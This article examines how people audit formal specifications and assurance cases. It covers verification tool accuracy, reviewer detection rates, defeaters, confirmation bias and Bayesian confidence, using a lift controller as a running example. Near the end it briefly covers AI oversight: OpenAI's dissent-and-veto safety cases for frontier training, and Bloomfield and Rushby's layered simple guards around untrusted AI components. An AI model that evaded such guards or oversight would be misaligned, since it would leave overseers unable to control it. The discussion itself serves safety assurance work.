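The last row assumes that the tax applies to the money the visitor spends. If it applies to the price of admission instead, the second column comes to $35.94, no other number of credits makes entry cheaper than $35.75, and the chatbot was right. The solver found a combination that few people would have tried, but the park has to decide what "expense" means. An auditor who sees the calculation line by line has a good chance of asking which meaning the park intends.

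### What the 99 per cent measures

AWS advertises this service in AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In the later post on refinement, AWS limits the claim to cases in which the translation into logic is unambiguous. The nearest published measure is what Bayless and colleagues call *soundness*. An and colleagues define it as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers checked)

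A tool that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100 per cent, because the denominator includes every answer checked. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is higher for cautious tools, and they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the tool approves.

They tested the tool on 563 questions and answers based on 59 documents. About a third of the answers were not valid, mostly because the researchers had removed or altered a condition. Each case ran three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. To check an answer, three language models translated it into logic separately, and the tool approved the answer only if the translations agreed and the claim followed from the policy. For comparison, the researchers also tried a single translation and a panel of three language models that judged the answers without any formal logic:

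| Method | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Right answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations must agree | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| One translation | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language models must agree, no logic | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |

The tool's soundness was above 99 per cent, but about one in 18 of its approvals was wrong, and it withheld approval from 85 per cent of the right answers. Its accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent.

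An and colleagues defend their measure by saying that customers want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. That is reasonable for a company that runs a chatbot. But someone who has just received an approved answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be wrong, and this depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 95 per cent of its answers were right and the tool's error rates stayed the same, only about 0.6 per cent of approvals would be wrong. An and colleagues concede, however, that real mistakes may be harder to catch than the altered conditions in the test.

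Requiring agreement among three translations reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, so double formalisation seems to help in practice. However, this design repeats the translation of only the chatbot's answer. If the rules extracted from the document are wrong, the verdict may still be wrong even when all three translations are perfect and agree. Human review protects against this, but the 99.4 per cent figure comes from policies that nobody had reviewed.

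A small case study tested the effect of review on Ryanair's refund policy. Before review, the tool approved 2 of the 18 wrong answers and 11 of the 44 right ones. After review, it approved none of the wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. The work took several person-hours. Only about a third of the 62 tests were new to the reviewed policy, and some of the others had guided the review, so the improvement on new questions could be smaller. Even if all the tests had been new, approving none of 18 wrong answers would be compatible with a true wrong-approval rate of up to about 15 per cent.

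The review exposed faults in both the translation and the original text. One rule denied refunds to passengers who did not take a flight that operated, while a later rule granted refunds to passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The tool reported a conflict because the translation had missed that the second rule was an exception to the first. Other problems were in the original text. For example, it said a refund might be available after a five-hour delay but did not make clear whether a passenger who travelled anyway could claim it, so the reviewers had to decide what the airline meant.

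### Requirements in restricted English

NASA's FRET, short for Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, asks engineers to write each requirement in a restricted form of English, which it translates into temporal logic by fixed rules. A sentence can have six parts: a scope, a condition, a component, the word "shall", a timing and a response. An engineer might write:

When jammed, the printer shall within 10 seconds satisfy warning_light.

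Formally, this means each time a jam begins, the light must be on at some moment in the next ten seconds. The light may flash once and stay dark for the rest of the jam. If the engineer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so the light could come on the next day and still meet the requirement. FRET displays a description and a diagram of each requirement, but both meanings are easy to miss in a sentence that reads like ordinary English.

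FRET also includes a simulator. The engineer sets the signals along a timeline, and the tool shows whether the requirement holds. If she entered a single flash during a long jam, the simulator would show that the requirement holds, and she could see that it is too weak. But she has to think of trying that case, whereas Access Analyzer and Automated Reasoning checks select what to show their users. The simulator is most useful to engineers who already suspect a fault, and combining it with generated cases would probably help everyone else.

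### The tools ARIA is funding

The auditing interfaces ARIA wants are at an earlier stage. Ammann's thesis replaced a plan to fine-tune AI models, and Ammann writes that £18 million went from that plan to the programme's tools. ARIA had committed all the money for tools by May 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

HASH leads the work on interaction. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, announced that HASH was studying how people and AI agents write, elicit and audit formal models and specifications together, and gave a tool called Brunch as one example. He also described Petrinaut, a browser-based editor and simulator that displays processes as diagrams called Petri nets. HASH has been trying out the programme's methods with firms in chemical and pharmaceutical supply chains. The announcement includes no evaluation of Brunch, such as figures on whether its users find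 more faults in specifications.

### Surveys and interviews

Much of what researchers know about the use of formal methods comes from asking people. For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods*, Hubert Garavel, Maurice ter Beek and Jaco van de Pol surveyed 130 specialists, who most often named engineers' lack of training as an obstacle to wider use. Specialists are well placed to judge such obstacles, but their opinions are weaker evidence about how well engineers would review specifications with more training, since experts in temporal logic also misread formulas when researchers tested them.

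Harrison Goldstein and colleagues interviewed 30 experienced users of property-based testing (the method QuickChick and Plausible use) at the trading firm Jane Street for *Property-Based Testing in Practice* (2024). These developers valued the method for testing complicated code and said it gave them more confidence than ordinary tests. That confidence may well be justified, but the interviews cannot establish this, because the developers found it hard to tell how effective their properties and generated inputs were.

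In September 2025, 27 researchers from universities and industry met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss how to write and check specifications. Chechik, Kang and colleagues report in *Specification Engineering* that the participants could not agree on what a specification is. Some used the word only for a description of expected behaviour, while others would have included almost anything programmers produce, even code. The group on validation found that the field has no shared definitions of specification quality, that validation is taught too little, and that many engineers undervalue domain modelling, which means describing the part of the world a system deals with.

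The participants wanted people to stay in charge of validation. One group strongly rejected using language models for verification, although it welcomed them as generators and explainers. Another thought it was a bad idea for non-experts to model a subject with a language model's help, because they cannot evaluate what it writes. That is a problem for any product that promises to let people without training in logic approve formal rules. The document view in Automated Reasoning checks partly addresses this, because the people who wrote a handbook are experts on its subject, but they still have to notice when a rule differs from the handbook sentence.

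In Pamela Zave's formal model of computer networks, 62 per cent of the text is there only to validate the model. Such indications of how much work thorough validation takes are rare. This one comes from a single expert's model, but it suggests that an organisation that budgets only for writing a specification will run short.

### What researchers have measured

The Dagstuhl report also summarises experiments by Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin, who tested 181 people on 59 formulas built from words such as "and", "or" and "not". Removing negations and using fewer operators were among the changes that helped readers most. Maoz and Shevrin then wrote software that rearranges formulas to make them easier to read, and an experiment with 57 people gave strong evidence that it works. A review tool could rearrange formulas this way without changing their meaning, since a solver can prove that the old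 and new versions are equivalent.

Alcino Cunha and colleagues got a more discouraging result with Alloy4Fun, a website where students practise formal specification. When a student's answer is wrong, the site shows a counterexample as a diagram. After hearing that some students struggled to understand these diagrams, the researchers ran a large study of several kinds of hint. Only a hint that gave the exact location of the error improved students' immediate performance, and none improved what they remembered later.

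The students were learning to correct specifications, which is harder than deciding whether a case is acceptable, so the result doesn't contradict the gains people made with TiCoder or PolicySummarizer. But it suggests that an auditor who recognises an unwanted case may still need help finding the faulty line. A teaching website has the right answer to compare against. Without one, a tool can at best show which rules permit the case.

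## Turning audit findings into a degree of confidence

An audit rarely ends in a plain yes or no. The reviewers may have a proof that the checker accepted, thirty cases they approved, an assumption nobody could confirm and a compiler they know little about, and somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the system. In safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers set out the grounds for such a decision in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough to use. If the argument is about safety, they usually call it a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as showing that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The context matters because a lift that stops slightly off level may suit an office but not a hospital that moves patients on trolleys.

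### A small assurance case

Suppose the owner of Jackson's lift wants to claim that whenever the doors open, the car is within a quarter of an inch of the floor. The controller's program comes with a formal guarantee that it switches the motor off as soon as the sensor for the requested floor comes on. The owner splits the claim into four parts and looks for a *defeater* for each, a specific reason to doubt the claim or its evidence:

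| Part | Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The program meets the specification | The build system reported success | The build system skips slow proofs |
| Specification | If the program meets the specification and the assumptions hold, the car is level when the doors open | Reviewers approved 30 simulated journeys | The specification leaves out the doors, so they may open while the car is moving |
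| Assumptions | The car coasts between 8 and 8.5 inches after the motor is off | Engineers measured 50 stops | They measured an empty car |
| Tools | The checker and the compiler work correctly | Other projects have used both for years | None of those projects used this lift's processor |

Each defeater requires different work. The owner can rerun the build with every proof switched on, add the doors to the specification, measure a full car, and test the compiled program on the right processor.

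Defeaters also differ in how much they weaken a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates *rebutting* defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from *undercutting* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. A measured stop of 10 inches would rebut the claim about coasting. The empty car only undercuts it, since a full car might coast just as far. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) also covers *undermining* defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the evidence itself, such as a badly calibrated gauge.

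The owner's argument has another gap. All four claims could be true even if the lift still runs last year's program because a technician never installed the new one. The case therefore needs a fifth claim, that the lift is running the program that the proof covers.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed a method that makes such gaps easier to find. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their manifesto, keeps the structure of ordinary assurance cases but asks for deductive steps wherever possible, so that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. An author who tries to write such a step from the lift's four claims will notice that they do not imply the conclusion. Once the steps are deductive, the remaining doubts concern particular claims and pieces of evidence, which people can check.

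*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes the method as assessing a case from three perspectives. In the positive perspective, the people writing the case build the argument and judge how strongly the evidence supports it. In the negative perspective, they look for defeaters and try to resolve them. The residual perspective covers the defeaters they cannot resolve, which somebody must explicitly accept before the case is complete. For example, the lift's owner might sign a document accepting that she cannot rule out a fault in the processor.

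Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0 so far. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that no more than two of the 19 practitioners in one study named it as a way of gaining confidence.

### Confirmation bias

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe, and will find it. One example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case but caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people responsible for the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years.

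Leveson would rather engineers start from the harm and work out how the system could cause it. Her method of hazard analysis looks beyond the machine to the people and organisations around it. Her critics and admirers largely agree on this point. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that complex systems often fail even though every component meets its requirements, because the components interact unexpectedly or the requirements were wrong. They add that such failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly.

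The search for defeaters is the main reply to Leveson. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes it as a way to reduce confirmation bias, in which authors write counterclaims and whole counter-cases that argue for the opposite conclusion. Defenders can add that hazard analysts have biases too, and that a written argument at least gives an outsider something specific to challenge.

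These replies help, but the people who write the case usually choose the defeaters. An author who wants approval can raise 20 weak objections, refute them all and leave out the strong one. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording, for each defeater, why somebody raised or dismissed it, what that judgement assumes, and how much harm the defeater could do to the argument. Suppose the lift's owner dismisses the objection about the empty car because "passengers weigh little compared with the car". If a card records that reason, others can challenge it, and anyone who learns that the tenants have started moving filing cabinets knows which decision to reopen.

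It is largely unknown whether reviewers notice flaws in a finished assurance case. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell and colleagues, draws partly on fallacies they had found in real safety arguments, so some flaws get past the people who approve these arguments, but the survey doesn't provide a detection rate. Experiments that plant flaws in whole assurance cases and count how many of them reviewers find are rare. The experiments on temporal formulas suggest that readers lean towards approval when they only need to find one good plan, and a persuasive document might well strengthen that tendency.

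OpenAI has recently tried to build disagreement into the process. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for what it does. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". A second person would write a dissent challenging the argument, the training team would have to answer it, and each senior reviewer could veto the run, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The guidelines do not cover deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. The blogger thezvi welcomed the plan but doubted that following all of it would amount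 to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). A required dissent is a sensible answer to Leveson, though a dissenter employed by the developer is less independent than an outside auditor.

### Defeaters from language models

Thinking of defeaters takes experience and some imagination, so several groups have tried using language models. The 2024 test of GPT-4 Turbo was an early attempt. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested models on two systems and found that the models could propose both defeaters that people had already recorded and plausible new ones. *SmartGSN* (2024) lists further work of this kind, as well as research in which GPT-4 wrote the safety cases.

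An auditor loses little by asking a model for these suggestions. But reproducing an existing list shows only that the model can find what people had already found, and someone has to judge the new suggestions. A better test would be to give two groups of reviewers the same flawed cases, show only one group the model's suggestions, and compare how many flawed cases each group approves.

### Scores for a whole case

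Someone who has to approve or reject a system may want a single number. One simple proposal is to count defeaters. If the authors found ten and resolved nine, they write 9|10, which Goodenough and colleagues call a Baconian probability. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* points out that this method does not define how much confidence should rise each time a defeater is resolved. The remaining defeater could be as minor as a worn label or as serious as a worn brake. Authors can also raise the score to 99|100 by adding 90 trivial objections and refuting them.

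More elaborate methods calculate confidence in the conclusion from confidence in its parts. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017). Their inventors had mostly supported the methods with examples that gave plausible results. Graydon and Holloway changed details of those examples and showed that every method could also give implausible results.

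A plain average is cruder than most of the methods they studied, but it shows how this can happen. Suppose the lift's owner is 99 per cent sure of four of her five claims but only 5 per cent sure that the car coasts the right distance. The average is about 80 per cent. But if the car coasts too far, it stops at the wrong height, so she can be at most 5 per cent sure of the conclusion.

A deductive argument allows a safer calculation. If the five claims together imply the conclusion, the conclusion can be false only if at least one of them is false. Suppose the owner is 95 per cent sure of each. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 5 × 5 per cent = 25 per cent, so she can be at least 75 per cent sure of the conclusion, whether or not the doubts are related. (If they are independent, the minimum is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.) A perfect proof would raise the 75 per cent minimum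 only to 80 per cent, because it removes one of the five doubts.

The 95 per cent is still somebody's opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that no single measurement can capture confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* claims only that its probabilities may help people compare options and decide which defeaters to investigate first, even if nobody should take the final figure literally. For the claim about the specification, though, data on reviewers could replace some of the opinion.

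### What an approval is worth

How far to trust an approved specification depends on how common faults were to begin with and on how well the reviewer separates faulty specifications from sound ones. Let *p* be the share of specifications that are faulty, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of sound specifications that the reviewer wrongly rejects. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an approved specification is faulty is

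*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top line represents the faulty specifications that the reviewer approves, and the bottom line represents everything she approves. We can compare two reviewers on 1,000 specifications, of which 200 are faulty, so *p* is 0.2. All the inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *d* and *f* for professional reviewers of specifications.

| Out of 1,000 specifications | Weaker reviewer (*d* = 0.3, *f* = 0.2) | Better reviewer (*d* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1) |
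|---|---|---|
| Faulty and approved | 140 | 20 |
| Sound and approved | 640 | 720 |
| Faulty and rejected | 60 | 180 |
| Sound and rejected | 160 | 80 |
| Share of approvals that are faulty | 18% | 3% |

The weaker reviewer rejects 220 specifications and probably looks strict, but her approval lowers the chance of a fault only from 20 per cent to 18 per cent. If *d* and *f* were equal, for example if a reviewer rejected 30 per cent of sound and faulty specifications alike, approval would not change the chance of a fault.

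The starting share of faulty specifications matters just as much. Auditors judged 14 per cent of a sample from *Formal Conjectures* unfaithful, and about half of CLEVER's reference specifications arguably wrong. With *p* at 0.5, 10 per cent of the specifications that even the better reviewer approved would be faulty. An organisation that switches to a faster but less careful AI system for writing specifications could therefore have less reason to trust the ones it approves, even if its reviewers stay the same.

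Human review also cannot easily meet the standards of the most critical systems. To cut the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to one in 1,000, a reviewer who wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound specifications would have to detect 99.6 per cent of faulty ones. Bloomfield and Rushby write that the strictest systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and that testing must be supported by a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. The chance that a specification is faulty is not directly comparable with a failure rate, because the fault may affect only inputs that hardly ever occur, or the program may be right although its specification is wrong, as happened with libcrux. But an 18 per cent chance of a fault is a poor basis for claiming one failure in a billion if nobody knows which inputs the fault affects.

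### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two equally good reviewers work separately and the organisation accepts a specification only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a fault is (1 − *d*)², and the chance that both approve a sound specification is (1 − *f*)². If they make exactly the same errors, these chances are 1 − *d* and 1 − *f*, the same as with one reviewer.

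| Share of accepted specifications that are faulty | One reviewer | Two, independent errors | Two, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker reviewers | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| Better reviewers | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

A second opinion therefore helps most when the first was already good. It would take 17 weaker reviewers with independent errors to do as well as one better reviewer, and together they would accept only about 18 of the 800 sound specifications.

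Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between the last two columns. Suppose half the faults that each better reviewer misses are missed by every reviewer, perhaps because the reviewers all learned the same meaning of a word, and that their other errors are independent. Out of 1,000 specifications, two reviewers then accept about 10.5 faulty ones and 648 sound ones, so 1.6 per cent of those accepted are faulty, five times the figure for independent errors. A third reviewer raises this share slightly, to 1.7 per cent, because she catches almost none of the remaining faults and mistakenly rejects another 65 sound specifications.

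Human readers can share misreadings, as language models can, so a different kind of check would usually help more than a third reader. For instance, someone who knows the subject but has never seen the formula could write test cases.

### Measuring reviewers with planted faults

An organisation can estimate *d* by *seeding* faults, which means adding specifications with known faults to the reviewers' ordinary work and counting how many they catch. To estimate *f*, it also needs some specifications that it has good reason to think are sound.

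Estimating *d* precisely takes many faults. If reviewers catch 18 of 20, the estimate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. With *p* at 0.2 and *f* at 0.1, the chance of a fault after approval could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 8 per cent. Catching 180 of 200 narrows that range to about 2 to 4 per cent.

The planted faults should resemble natural ones. Endres and colleagues found that deliberate mistakes in programs were easier to catch than natural ones, and the same may be true of specifications. Corrected errors from real projects, such as those in *Formal Conjectures*, are a good source, though a reviewer who knows the project may recognise some. Faults that nobody has noticed will be missing from any such set, so the measured *d* is probably too high.

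Reviewers should be told that some specifications contain planted faults, if only because they will otherwise feel tricked, but they should not be told which ones. Knowing about the faults may make them more careful than usual. If the organisation plants faults all the time, this extra care becomes normal, which is an advantage. Someone has to keep a list of the planted faults and make sure none ends up in a product.

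### Acting on what remains

Whether a 3 per cent chance of a fault is acceptable depends on the consequences of relying on a faulty specification. Suppose the harm from relying on a faulty one is 50 times the benefit of relying on a sound one. Relying on the specification is then worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 51, or just under 2 per cent. One of the better reviewers would not bring the chance that low. Two would if their errors were independent, and would only just do so if their errors were partly shared, as in the example. When the harm is injury or death, the people at risk may reject this kind of trade-off altogether.

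If the doubt is too large, the owner can narrow the claim. For example, if engineers have measured the lift with up to four passengers but not with eight, the owner could restrict the claim to four. This resolves the defeater, but the guarantee now depends on no more than four people getting in. A notice on the wall makes that an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, and people ignore notices. A load sensor that keeps the lift from starting when it is overloaded would be better, though its accuracy would be another assumption to check. Narrowing the claim doesn't help if it no longer covers how people use the system.

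The owner can also monitor an assumption while the system runs. Instead of relying on someone to predict brake wear years in advance, the lift could measure how far it coasts at every stop and call an engineer if the distance falls below 8.1 inches or rises above 8.4. Both limits are inside the range that the guarantee needs. If the distance gets worse before the engineer comes, the lift can let its passengers out and shut down.

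A monitor helps only if it measures the right thing and there is something safe to do when it raises the alarm. At Warsaw, a monitor that read the shock absorbers would have made the same error as the software and indicated that the aircraft was still in the air. Even a correct alarm would have come when the crew had only seconds to act. Nobody can monitor an assumption that nobody has noticed, although unexplained near misses sometimes reveal such assumptions.

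Bloomfield and Rushby give monitors a larger role in systems that contain AI. They consider proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative and would trust the AI component as little as possible. They would have simpler systems guard it, adding further guards behind those where necessary, so that engineers can build and assure the last guard by conventional methods. The guard also needs a specification, but it may be short enough for people to audit well. The approach is harder when the guard needs AI to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car that has to recognise other road users.

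The remaining choice is to not rely on the guarantee. The lift's owner can still use the proved program, which may well be better than the old one, while she keeps paying for the inspections, mechanical stops and staff training she would have needed without a proof. She does not treat the proof as a reason to remove any safeguard until someone has measured a full car and added the doors to the specification.
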